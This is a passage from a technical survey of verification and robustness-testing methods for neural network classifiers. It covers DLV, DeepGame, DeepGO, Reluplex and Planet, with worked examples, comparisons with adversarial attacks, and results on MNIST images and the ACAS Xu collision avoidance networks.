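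For another street sign, DLV found no class change when it manipulated 20,000 neurons, less than 1% of the layer, and reported the image safe. Huang and colleagues suggest that changing its class takes more complex manipulations of more neurons. The 20,000 neurons allow about 10^9,542 joint manipulations, which the division into features reduces to fewer than a million. The result is evidence that this sign is harder to attack in this way than the other one, but it does not prove that the network would classify every slightly altered image of the sign correctly.

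### Comparison with two attacks

Huang and colleagues also used 500 randomly selected MNIST images to compare DLV with two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the gradient attack from the previous section. The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) calculates how strongly each pixel affects the class scores and changes the most influential ones.

The results below are for settings at which all three methods had a high success rate. For FGSM, ε is the change to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. For JSMA, θ is the amount by which the attack changes a pixel.

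| Method | Setting | Images with a class change | Average distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | largest |
| DLV | up to 450 neurons | 98% | in between |
| JSMA | θ = 0.4 | 99% | smallest |

The methods rank in the same order by L1 distance as by L2 distance. DLV's advantage over FGSM is less impressive than it may seem, because changing every pixel by 0.4 is a very large and visible alteration. JSMA succeeded more often than DLV, and with smaller distances. Huang and colleagues mention that small distances may have a drawback, because an adversarial example close to the original may be less likely to fool a second network trained on the same data.

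DLV took one to two minutes per image. JSMA took about ten minutes but covered all ten classes in that time, so Huang and colleagues consider the two running times similar. FGSM processes a whole set of images together and was the fastest per image.

DLV was therefore about as successful as established attacks at finding adversarial examples, even though it searched quite differently. FGSM and JSMA use derivatives to decide which pixels to change, whereas DLV selected neurons by their activations alone. Huang and colleagues report that changing about a dozen hidden neurons was often enough to find an adversarial example quickly, even in networks with thousands of them. DLV also worked on convolutional networks that the researchers had not simplified or designed for verification. The adversarial examples it found are as valid as those found by any other method.

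The comparison also shows that a failed search by DLV does not guarantee that no adversarial example exists nearby. With a 98% success rate, DLV failed to change the class of 10 of the 500 images, while JSMA failed on only 5. JSMA therefore found adversarial examples for at least 5 of the 10 images where DLV found none. This does not contradict DLV's results, because JSMA's altered images may lie outside the region that DLV searched.

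### The gap between the theorem and the tool

According to Theorem 2, an exhaustive search that finds no class change proves the whole region safe, provided that the manipulations are minimal, meaning that no step skips over inputs the network would classify differently. DLV falls short of the theory in several ways.

| What the theory requires | What DLV did on the image networks |
|---|---|
| The steps cover the whole region around the layer's activations | It changed only selected neurons, at most 150 of 21,632 in the main MNIST experiment |
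| No step passes over a pocket of another class | It moved activations in steps of 1 without checking the values in between |
| Chains in a deeper layer reproduce each earlier step exactly | It accepted approximate chains with precision ε = 1.0 |
| The search follows every permitted sequence of steps | It followed a single path or a random selection of paths |

Leaving out most of the neurons has the largest effect. A full search of a region in which only the 150 selected neurons vary would give a valid guarantee, but only for images whose activations in all the other neurons stay exactly the same. Ordinary changes to an image, such as rain or a shift in lighting, alter many neurons at once, so few of the images that matter in practice would meet this condition.

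The selection also causes a problem in deeper layers. Changing one neuron normally affects several neurons in the next layer, but DLV has to select only one of them. If it holds the others at their original values, the search misses some of the activations that the earlier change can produce. A "safe" result in the deeper layer then does not imply that the previous layer is safe, which is what searching deeper was meant to show.

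The precision setting ε was also looser on images, at 1.0 compared with 0.1 in the two-dimensional example. The last step of a chain can therefore be ten times as long, which makes a class change easier to miss.

When DLV reported "safe", it meant that the tool had found no class change among the combinations it tried. For a small enough problem, it could have tried them all. Two features of five neurons each, for example, allow 3^10 − 1 = 59,048 joint manipulations, which a computer can check. Such a search would be exhaustive for those ten neurons and step lengths, but it would not cover the activations between the steps.

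Huang and colleagues conclude that verification is "exponential in the number of features" and "has prohibitive complexity for larger images". The count of 7,260 manipulations for MNIST grows only in proportion to the number of features because it treats each feature separately. Full verification grows exponentially if it has to consider features jointly. Each MNIST feature has 243 possible settings, including the original one, so 30 features have 243^30, or 3^150, joint settings. The division into features was supposed to avoid this number, and it does so only if the combinations are not checked.

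DLV's developers expected to speed it up by running it on many processors in parallel. That would help find adversarial examples, but dividing 10^71 combinations among a thousand processors would still leave each with 10^68. They also asked whether many activations could be analysed together instead of one by one, which is the approach later verifiers took.

### What later surveys made of the guarantee

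Later surveys disagree about whether DLV is sound and complete. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) calls it both, and concludes that if DLV finds no adversarial example, none exists for the region and manipulations considered. It also calls DLV scalable, citing the experiments on a network with more than 100 million parameters.

The claim about soundness is right for the theory, and the survey does mention that the method relies on discrete images and minimal manipulations. But the claim overstates what was shown for the tool, because Huang and colleagues did not show that the steps in their image experiments were minimal. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of what DLV could verify. In their 2018 survey, Huang and colleagues explain that researchers measure the difficulty of verification by the number of hidden neurons for methods that translate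 the whole network into constraints, and by the number of input dimensions for methods that manipulate the input. DLV is closer to the second kind. A larger network makes each run slower, but the number of runs depends on how many neurons the user lets DLV change. DLV could work with VGG16 because it changed only a small part of the network.

Liu and colleagues describe the original method as always complete but sound only when the search tree is minimal, which agrees with the theorems. They describe their own version of DLV, which searches heuristically, as sound but not complete.

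Meng and colleagues give the harshest assessment, writing that the approach does not guarantee completeness, that soundness is also challenging, and that it does not scale to larger networks. Liu and colleagues disagree with them about completeness, perhaps because one group was considering the practical tool and the other the exhaustive search in the theory. Meng and colleagues are right that verification does not scale to larger networks, although DLV could find adversarial examples in very large ones.

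The 2018 survey, whose first author also led the work on DLV, repeats the original claim that the framework guarantees finding a misclassification if one exists, but acknowledges that the complexity is high. It groups DLV with methods that compute upper and lower bounds and bring them closer together, rather than with methods that have deterministic guarantees, which state exactly whether a property holds. This is an odd fit, since DLV reports whether the class changes and does not compute a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. According to the survey, later papers showed how to guarantee minimal manipulations with a Lipschitz constant, a number that bounds how fast the network's output can change with its input.

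## Search as a game with Lipschitz bounds, 2017 to 2019

DLV's "safe" answers were not justified, because they assumed that its steps never skipped over a small region of another class, and nobody could check this. From 2017, Kwiatkowska's group replaced this assumption with a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that moving the input by a distance r changes the network's output by at most K times r.

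For example, Network A's margin changes by at most 1 per unit of input, so K = 1. The margin is 0.4 at the original input, x = 0, so it cannot become negative before x = 0.4. A single run of the network therefore proves that every input closer than 0.4 to the original has the same class.

All common types of network have a Lipschitz constant if their inputs are bounded. The harder problems are finding a constant small enough to be useful and covering a region with hundreds of dimensions in a feasible number of runs.

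### A game with features and pixels

*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) presented the search as a game between two players. Player I picks a feature of the image, and Player II picks pixels in that feature and changes them. They take turns until the class changes or the image leaves the region. Player II can help Player I find a close adversarial example, work against Player I, or choose at random.

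Their tool, SafeCV, finds features with the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), a computer vision method that does not use neural networks. SIFT locates distinctive light or dark spots and gives each one a position, a size and a strength. SafeCV uses these to set the probability of changing each pixel, so it changes pixels near strong spots more often. In the experiments, each move set one pixel to its highest or lowest value. SafeCV needs only the network's output scores, whereas DLV used the network's internal activations.

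Wicker and colleagues gave SafeCV one minute per image on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, its adversarial examples changed 14.1 pixels on average. Two improved versions of the saliency map attack JSMA changed 17 and 20, while the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the network's weights to solve an optimisation problem, changed 8.5.

They also tested the winning network from a competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard camera images. Each image has 37,632 input values, and changing an average of 4.85 of them changed the network's classification. SafeCV took 0.3 seconds per image. In a second test, it changed the network's output to "green" for all 500 images that the network had not already classified as green.

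These results show that SafeCV is a fast attack, but Wicker and colleagues also wanted a guarantee. They proposed searching a grid of images with spacing τ and proved that a search that finds no class change is conclusive if τ ≤ 2ℓ/K, where ℓ is the smallest change in confidence between any two inputs with different classes.

If inputs can take any real value, no positive τ is small enough to meet this condition, because two inputs just on either side of a class boundary have almost the same scores, which makes ℓ effectively zero. Wicker and colleagues suggested estimating ℓ from the training and test images, but that estimate does not account for other inputs.

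The theorem also relies on every input being within L1 distance τ/2 of a grid point. That is true for a single input value, but with two values, the centre of a square grid cell is τ away from every corner.

### The maximum safe radius on a grid

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) corrected both problems and introduced DeepGame, a tool that estimates the maximum safe radius, the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. The distance to any adversarial example is an upper bound on this radius, and a proof that a smaller region around the input is safe gives a lower bound.

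The grid version of the problem is limited to grid points, which are inputs whose entries each differ from the original's by a whole multiple of τ. The goal is to find the distance from the original to the nearest adversarial example among them. This distance cannot be smaller than the true maximum safe radius, because every grid point is also an ordinary input.

To bound the error in the other direction, one needs to know how far an input can be from the grid. Let n be the number of input values. Each grid cell is a cube with sides of length τ, and in the Lₖ distance its opposite corners are

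d(k, τ) = (n τᵏ)^(1/k)

apart. This equals nτ in L1, √n · τ in L2 and τ in L∞. Every input in the region lies within half this distance of a grid point. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels and a step of one grey level (1/255), half of d(k, τ) is about 0.055 in L2 and about 1.5 in L1.

The class must not change between a grid point and the inputs around it. Let g be the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores at a grid point. The score of the leading class can fall while another class's score rises, so the two classes' Lipschitz constants add up. Let K be the largest such sum. Wu and colleagues require

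d(k, τ) ≤ 2g / K

at every grid point. This means that the gap is too large to disappear within a distance of half d(k, τ).

If the condition holds, the grid version overestimates the maximum safe radius by at most half d(k, τ). To see why, suppose the nearest adversarial example y lies between grid points. Some grid point is within half d(k, τ) of y. If that point had the original class, the condition would guarantee that y had it too. The grid point must therefore also be an adversarial example, and it is at most half d(k, τ) further from the original input than y is.

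This argument uses the condition only at grid points with the original class, so adversarial grid points don't need to be checked. For network A, K is 1 and d(k, τ) is τ, so the margin at the remaining points must be at least τ/2.

- With a step of 1/3, the margins are 0.4, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.4. No grid point is misclassified, but the condition requires a margin of 0.17. The check fails, so the verifier does not declare the region safe, whereas the earlier framework did.
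- With a step of 0.25, the search finds an adversarial example at 0.5. The other margins are all at least 0.15, and the condition requires 0.125. The check succeeds, which places the maximum safe radius between 0.375 and 0.5. Its true value is 0.4.

However, the condition is much harder to meet for images than for network A. If the grid contains an adversarial example, one can walk from it back to the original image by changing one pixel at a time by τ. Somewhere on the way, a point with the original class is next to a point with a different class. One step between them changes the class, so the margin at the point with the original class is at most Kτ. In L2, the condition requires a margin of at least (√n/2)Kτ, which is 14Kτ for 784 pixels.

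In L2, the condition therefore fails for any image with more than four input values if the grid contains an adversarial example. The same happens in L1 for images with more than two input values, but not in L∞. The theorem can still prove that a region around an image is safe. A smaller region that passes the check also gives a valid lower bound on the maximum safe radius, but the gap between the lower and upper bounds can be larger than half of d(k, τ).

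### Searching the tree of moves

DeepGame arranges the possible moves in a tree. Player I chooses a feature, and Player II raises or lowers one input value in that feature by τ. When computing the maximum safe radius, both players have the same goal of finding the closest adversarial example, so the game is an ordinary search that makes each decision in two stages.

The tree is far too large to explore completely. With n choices per move and paths of up to h moves, it has about nʰ nodes, which Wu and colleagues estimate at roughly 1000^20 (10^60) for small images such as those in MNIST and 50,000^100 (about 10^470) for ImageNet. They therefore use one algorithm to find upper bounds and another to find lower bounds, and can stop either at any time.

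**Monte Carlo tree search** provides the upper bounds. It starts at the original image and repeats four stages:

1. It follows moves it has tried before until it reaches the edge of the explored part of the tree.
2. It adds the next possible moves to the tree.
3. From each new position, it plays random moves until the class changes or the image leaves the region.
4. It passes the final distance back up the path and updates the average for each move.

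The first stage has to balance moves that have worked well against moves that it has rarely tried. DeepGame gives each move the weight

d / (average distance) + √(2 ln N / N′)

where d is the radius of the region, N the number of visits to the current position and N′ the number of visits to the position after the move. It then picks a move at random with probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose d is 10 and the search is choosing between two moves. It has tried the first move 10 times, with an average distance of 4, and the second move twice, with an average distance of 5. The first move's weight is 2.5 + 0.7 = 3.2, and the second's is 2 + 1.6 = 3.6. The search is slightly more likely to pick the second move, because two attempts give little information about it.

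The distance to any adversarial example found this way is an upper bound on the maximum safe radius, whatever the Lipschitz constant. The search would find the nearest one on the grid, but only after exploring the whole tree.

**A\* search** provides the lower bounds. For each position, it calculates the distance travelled from the original image plus an estimate of the distance remaining, then continues from the position with the smallest total. The estimate must be admissible, meaning it never exceeds the true remaining distance. DeepGame uses g/K, since the class cannot change until the gap g has closed. On network A, the total at x = 0.25 is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.4, while the nearest adversarial example on the grid is at 0.5.

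The lower bound increases each time DeepGame finishes exploring the tree to a given depth without finding a class change. Wu and colleagues assume that all positions at the same depth are equally far from the original. This is true in L1 if no move undoes another. But in L2, two steps on the same pixel cover a distance of 2τ, while one step on each of two pixels covers about 1.41τ. In L2, adding the estimate to the distance travelled can therefore overestimate the total distance, even if the estimate is admissible, so the first adversarial example A\* reaches may not be the closest.

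**Alpha-beta pruning** handles a different problem, feature robustness, in which the players compete. Player I picks features where adversarial examples are far away, and Player II looks for the closest ones within them. Wu and colleagues give a simple example with a picture of a cat. An attacker needs to alter two pixels to change the class if any part of the picture is allowed, but three if limited to the sky or the cat, four if limited to the trees and five if limited to the grass. Restricting the attacker to the grass would therefore protect against changes of up to four pixels.

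Pruning skips parts of the tree that cannot affect the result. Suppose the program has already found that the grass needs five changes. If it then finds an adversarial example with three changes in the sky, it can stop searching the sky without checking whether two would be enough, because Player I will prefer the grass either way.

### How far the bounds converged

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues let DeepGame change any pixel of an MNIST image of a 4. After a few iterations, the L2 bounds on the maximum safe radius were 0.012 and 2.84. The lower bound corresponds to changing one pixel by three grey levels, and the upper bound to turning eight pixels from black to white. The upper bound was over 200 times the lower one, so the two were too far apart to show much about how robust the network is on this image.

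Even the lower bound needs a correction, because DeepGame's algorithm calculates it only for grid points. Covering the images between them requires subtracting half of d(2, τ). For 784 pixels, the corrected bound is positive only if the step τ is below about 0.0009, which is less than a quarter of a grey level. Wu and colleagues do not state the step or the Lipschitz constant for this run.

Each iteration of Monte Carlo tree search typically took minutes. Each A\* iteration also took minutes at first, but up to hours as the tree grew. To see how the number of pixels affects the bounds, Wu and colleagues divided the same image into 10 features and ran DeepGame for a fixed 10 iterations of Monte Carlo tree search and 1,000 of A\*. The gap between the bounds widened as they let DeepGame change more features, from 2 to all 10.

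The bounds were closer together for the feature robustness of a CIFAR-10 image of a ship, also with 10 features. Three iterations reduced the upper bound from 2.38 to 1.75, and the lower bound was 0.48. In three of the features, changing a single input value was enough to change the class.

Wu and colleagues concluded that at least one feature of a traffic sign showing a speed limit of 70 was robust, because Monte Carlo tree search found no adversarial example in it. But a random search can establish robustness only if it covers the entire tree.

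### Optimising one input inside another

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, replaced the fixed grid with a search that uses earlier results to choose where to run the network next. Their tool, DeepGO, calculates the lowest and highest values that an output can take over a region. If the output is the margin and its lowest value is positive, the region is safe.

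With one input, DeepGO starts by running the network at both ends of the interval. The output cannot fall faster than K per unit of distance, so a line sloping down from each end stays below the graph. The two lines meet at the lowest value that the output could possibly have in between. For an interval from a to b and an output w, this value is

(w(a) + w(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2.

DeepGO runs the network at the point where the lines meet, which splits the interval in two, and calculates a new bound for each part. It then repeats this in the part with the lowest bound. The bounding lines form a sawtooth that rises towards the graph. DeepGO stops when the lowest point of the sawtooth is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest output found so far.

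Three runs are enough to prove network B safe. Its margin is 0.1 at both ends of the interval from 0 to 1. With K = 1, the first lower bound is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, at x = 0.5. The actual margin there is 0.6. Each half of the interval now has a lower bound of (0.1 + 0.6)/2 − 0.25 = 0.1, so the margin is positive everywhere.

With several inputs, DeepGO nests these searches. For each value of the first input it tries, it minimises over the second, and for each value of the second, over the third. If every search took 10 runs, two inputs would take 100 runs and eight would take 100 million. DeepGO can save time by concentrating on the most promising searches, but the problem remains NP-complete.

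Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with Reluplex and SHERLOCK, two solvers that translate the network into constraints. They trained six two-input networks on the data from the SHERLOCK experiments and took the other tools' running times from the SHERLOCK paper. The table shows four of the six networks.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Reluplex | SHERLOCK | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 min 55 s | 1.9 s | 0.4 s |
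| 1 | 200 | 13 min 58 s | 2.4 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | timeout | 7 min 58 s | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | timeout | 9 min 48 s | 15.1 s |

DeepGO's advantage is striking because it ran on a laptop, while the others ran on a 23-core workstation. But two inputs are close to the best case for DeepGO, and the comparison doesn't show how the methods compare on images with hundreds of pixels.

To test DeepGO on images, Ruan and colleagues trained seven networks with 5 to 19 layers on MNIST digits reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. They chose four features of eight pixels each and varied one feature at a time, letting its pixels take any value while the other 188 stayed fixed. For one feature of an image of a 0, a network's confidence in the correct class stayed between 74.36% and 99.98%. No other class could exceed 25.64%, so DeepGO reported the image safe for that feature. For an image of a 9, the 19-layer network's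 confidence could fall to 1.8%. None of the seven networks was safe for every image and feature.

### Counting changed pixels

DeepGame's error bound does not apply to the L0 distance, the number of changed pixels. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool for this distance called L0-TRE, also known as DeepTRE.

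L0-TRE first changes one pixel at a time, searching for the value that most reduces the network's confidence in the original class. If no single pixel can change the class, it moves on to pairs, then to triples. Each completed round raises the lower bound by one pixel. It finds an upper bound by combining the most damaging changes until the network assigns a different class. It also averages the safe radii over a set of test images, and Ruan and colleagues call this average global robustness.

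Their program runs many of these searches at once on a graphics processor. For 20 MNIST images, the first round consists of 15,680 searches, one per pixel and image. The number then grows quickly. A single image has 784 pixels, but 306,936 pairs and about 80 million triples. (Later verifiers for few-pixel changes reduce this number by checking larger, overlapping sets of pixels.)

The lower bound also depends on a shortcut. In each round, L0-TRE takes the change that most reduces the original class's confidence and checks whether it changes the class. This check is conclusive when there are two classes, but may not be when there are more. For example, the largest reduction might leave the original class at 40% and two others at 30% each, so the class stays the same. A different change might leave the original class at 45% but raise another to 50%, which changes the class despite the smaller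 reduction.

Ruan and colleagues tested L0-TRE on 15 networks, including five large ImageNet classifiers such as VGG-19 and ResNet-101. Wu and colleagues later compared L0-TRE with DeepGame and other tools on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, counting only those the network classified correctly. The table gives the average number of changed pixels and the average time per image.

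| Tool | MNIST pixels | MNIST time | CIFAR-10 pixels | CIFAR-10 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.1 | 4.1 s | 2.9 | 5.1 s |
| Carlini–Wagner | 7.1 | 17.1 s | 3.5 | 15.6 s |
| L0-TRE | 10.9 | 0.17 s | 2.6 | 0.25 s |
| DLV | 13.0 | 181 s | 3.5 | 158 s |
| SafeCV | 28.0 | 12.4 s | 9.2 | 26.3 s |
| JSMA | 33.9 | 3.2 s | 19.6 | 0.8 s |

DeepGame and L0-TRE were therefore competitive attacks. For this comparison, DeepGame used A\* with an inadmissible estimate, which finds adversarial examples faster but gives no lower bounds, so the table does not measure the strength of DeepGame's guarantees.

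### What a guarantee costs

As with DLV, the running time of these tools depends more on how many input values may change than on the size of the network. Wu and colleagues proved that the time to solve their game grows polynomially with d/τ, the radius divided by the step, and exponentially with the number of input values. DeepGO could therefore analyse 19-layer networks when only eight pixels varied, but could not have done so if every pixel in the image had varied.

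The size of the network still matters indirectly, because it affects the Lipschitz constant. A simple way to find a valid constant is to calculate how much each layer can stretch a distance and multiply the results. In network A, each of the two layers can stretch an L2 distance by √2, which gives K = 2, but the true constant is 1 because only one of the two hidden neurons is active at a time. Such overestimates can multiply with depth. If each of 19 layers contributed a factor of 2, the product would be 524,288, even if the output never changed nearly that fast.

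A constant that is too large never makes a "safe" answer wrong, but it makes safety harder to prove. With K = 2 instead of 1, DeepGO's method needs five runs instead of three to prove network B safe. The grid check on network A now fails at a step of 0.25, because it requires a margin of 0.25 where the margin is only 0.15. A smaller step can compensate, but halving the step for a 784-pixel image multiplies the number of grid points by about 2^784, or 10^236.

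A constant that is too small is worse, because the search can then report an unsafe region as safe. To speed up DeepGO, Ruan and colleagues estimate K by taking the steepest slope between neighbouring points already tried and multiplying it by a factor slightly greater than 1. On network A, the margin is 0.4 at both ends of the interval, so the slope between them is zero. If DeepGO used this estimate from the start, K would be zero, both bounds would be 0.4, and it would stop and report the region as safe, missing the pocket between 0.4 and 0.6.

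Ruan and colleagues argue that the estimate eventually exceeds the true constant as the number of points grows without limit, but every run stops after finitely many points. Starting with more points would reveal the pocket in network A, though the search could still miss a narrower one. When K is an estimate, a "safe" result depends on the unchecked assumption that K is at least as large as the true constant. DeepGame does not calculate the constant itself, so it has the same weakness if the user gives it an estimate.

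Later tools extended these methods to other networks without removing this difficulty. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) adapts DeepGame to networks that classify videos. Player I picks the optical flow between two frames, which is the apparent motion of each pixel, and Player II changes it. A\* again provides the lower bounds, while a gradient-based search replaces Monte Carlo tree search for the upper bounds. The Lipschitz condition limits how far the video itself may change in one step, but each step of the game changes the optical flow. Wu and Kwiatkowska note that the relation between changes in the flow and changes in the video depends on how the flow is extracted, and they leave this relation open.

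*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) extends DeepGO's method to recurrent networks, which process sequences by feeding earlier results back in. The paper proves that these networks also have a Lipschitz constant if their inputs are bounded. Its tool, DeepAgn, needs only the network's confidence scores and finds the maximum safe radius by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. However, it still estimates K from sampled slopes.

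A method can use the network's weights to prove an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant instead of estimating the constant from samples. *ReachLipBnB* (2022) calculates this bound once with LipSDP, an optimisation technique that gives tighter results than multiplying the layers' constants, and then splits the region into smaller and smaller boxes. The lower bounds are conservative, but they improve as the boxes shrink, and they hold even if the program never samples the steepest part of the network.

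## Exact solvers for continuous regions, 2017 to 2019

While Kwiatkowska's group developed its searches, other researchers verified networks without grids or Lipschitz constants. They wrote the network as a set of equations and inequalities, added the limits of the region, and had a solver either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists. The variables can take any real value, so the solver cannot miss a class change between grid points. The method requires access to the network's weights, and every layer has to be piecewise linear, as ReLU layers are.

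### Fixing every ReLU leaves a linear problem

The weighted sums in a network are linear equations. A ReLU is not linear, but it has only two states, and each can be written as one linear equation and one linear inequality. When the ReLU is on, its input is at least 0 and its output equals its input. When it is off, its input is at most 0 and its output is 0.

If the state of every ReLU is fixed, finding the smallest margin among the inputs that produce this pattern of states is a linear program. Bastani and colleagues also fixed the states to get a linear program, but they used only the pattern of the original image. An exact solver has to account for every pattern that can occur in the region.

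Network A has two ReLUs, with inputs x − 0.5 and 0.5 − x, so it has four on/off patterns. A ReLU whose input is exactly 0 counts as both on and off.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs with this pattern | Margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | on | 0 to 0.5 | 0.4 − x | −0.1, at x = 0.5 |
| on | off | 0.5 to 1 | x − 0.6 | −0.1, at x = 0.5 |
| on | on | only 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| off | off | only 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

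The first linear program already finds the adversarial example at 0.5. For network B, the smallest margins are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6, which proves that the network is safe for every real number between 0 and 1.

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. General-purpose SMT solvers tended to work through a large share of them, so they could handle only very small networks. The 2017 tools were designed to rule out many patterns at once.

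### Reluplex: repair first, split later

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapted the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex assigns a value to every variable and adjusts these values to bring them all within their lower and upper limits. The equations express some variables, called dependent, in terms of the others, called free. An update changes a free variable and recalculates those that depend on it. A pivot rewrites an equation so that a dependent variable and a free one swap roles. If a variable is outside its limits and no permitted change can bring it closer, the problem has no solution.

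Reluplex uses two variables for each ReLU, one for its input and one for its output, and lets them disagree for a while. It repeats these steps:

1. It uses simplex moves to bring every variable within its limits.
2. It looks for a ReLU whose output does not match its input. If there is none, the current values describe a real run of the network, and Reluplex reports them as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, it repairs the mismatch by changing either the output or the input, with a pivot first if necessary. This can push other variables outside their limits, so it returns to the first step.
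4. If it has had to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off.

Suppose the solver is searching for an input of network A with a margin of 0 or less, and starts with x = 0 and both ReLU outputs at 0. The second ReLU's input is 0.5, so its output should also be 0.5. Raising the output to 0.5 would bring the margin to 0.4, which is above the limit, so the solver instead lowers the ReLU's input to 0, which moves x to 0.5. Both ReLUs then have an input and output of 0, the margin is −0.1, and the solver has found the adversarial example without splitting.

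Network B shows why splitting is sometimes necessary. Its margin is 0.6 minus the two ReLU outputs, so an adversarial example would need the outputs to sum to more than 0.6. Each output can reach 0.5, so their separate limits do not rule this out. But if the first ReLU is off, its output is 0 and the second is at most 0.5. If the first is on, x is at least 0.5, so the second output is 0 and the first is at most 0.5. The sum therefore never exceeds 0.5, and the network is safe.

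Here, fixing the state of one ReLU also settled the other. Reluplex recalculates the variables' bounds during the search to find such consequences. In Katz and colleagues' experiments, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the rest. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies which split caused it, so it can sometimes undo several splits at once.

Katz and colleagues proved that the procedure is sound and complete. But their program uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and they acknowledge that rounding errors keep it from being strictly sound.

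### Proofs about a collision avoidance system

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that issues turn instructions to an unmanned aircraft so that it avoids another aircraft, called the intruder. The original design looked up the instructions in a table of more than 2 GB, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 MB in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs describe the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for the possible instructions: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the instruction with the lowest score.

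The Reluplex paper first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours. Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds each. The optimiser Gurobi answered three, the SMT solvers Yices and MathSat two each, and CVC4 and Z3 none. Gurobi was fast on the questions that did not require splitting into cases and ran out of time on the rest.

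They then checked ten properties that the system should have. The table shows seven of them, with the total time for all the networks in each row.

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timeout for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar to the above | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated instruction | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
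| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | The network never advises "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left | The network advises a strong right turn | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation | The network never advises a strong turn | Timeout for 1 network | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | The network advises "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Refuted for 1 network | 11 hours |

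The 35 violations of the second property were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The violation in the last row was a real fault. The network's output differed from the original table, as simulations had also suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it. Reluplex proved each of the remaining three properties for a single network, in 5.5 to 50 hours.

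These properties are more like ordinary software specifications than the robustness of an image classifier is, because an engineer can state what the aircraft should do in a whole range of situations. Earlier certification work had used a test of 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out faults between the tested cases. The proofs can rule out those faults, but only for the properties that have been specified.

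Katz and colleagues also tested robustness at five arbitrary inputs of one network. Three had no adversarial example within an L∞ radius of 0.1, the largest tested. Proof time rose steeply with the radius, and for one input it went from 6 seconds at 0.01 to about four hours at 0.1.

Later work applied Reluplex to regions derived from data instead of regions with a hand-chosen radius. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes how researchers grouped about 2.7 million ACAS Xu inputs into clusters that share the same correct advice, then checked the region around each cluster. They proved that the network never gives wrong advice in 125 of the regions, and they ruled out specific wrong advice in another 52.

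### Planet and the linear approximation

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presented a solver called Planet, which also handles max-pooling, a common operation in image networks that outputs the largest of several values. Planet chooses the ReLUs' states one at a time. After each choice, it checks for a solution to a linear approximation of the network, in which the outputs of undecided ReLUs can differ from their exact values within limits. If even the approximation has no solution, Planet discards every pattern of states that contains the choices responsible.

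Let z be a ReLU's input, y its output, and l and u the lower and upper limits of z, with l negative and u positive. The approximation requires

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe the smallest triangle that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. In network B, both ReLU inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so each output is at most 0.5z + 0.25. The two inputs add up to 0, so the outputs add up to at most 0.5. The margin is therefore at least 0.1, and the approximation proves network B safe without splitting.

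*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes the solvers Reluplex and Planet as forms of branch and bound, and notes that Planet's approximation is tighter than the one implicit in Reluplex.

On a small MNIST classifier with 95% accuracy, Planet took under two minutes to prove that changing the brightness of each pixel away from the border by up to 8% could not make the network classify a particular 3 as a 4. With a limit of 12%, it had not produced an answer after four hours. Ehlers also tried manipulations meant to resemble stains on scanned paper. Pixels could change by large amounts, but the changes to neighbouring pixels could differ by at most 5% of the brightness range. Planet proved in nine minutes that no such stain could make the network classify the 3 as a 4.

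Ehlers also compared Planet with Gurobi on 500 questions about a network that predicts vehicle collisions. Gurobi alone was too slow to be practical, but with Planet's linear approximation it was slightly faster than Planet in most cases. An existing optimiser could evidently verify a network if given a good enough description of it.

### The mixed-integer encoding

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, showed how much the description matters. A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a for each ReLU that can be in either state, with a = 1 for on and a = 0 for off:

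- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u · a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

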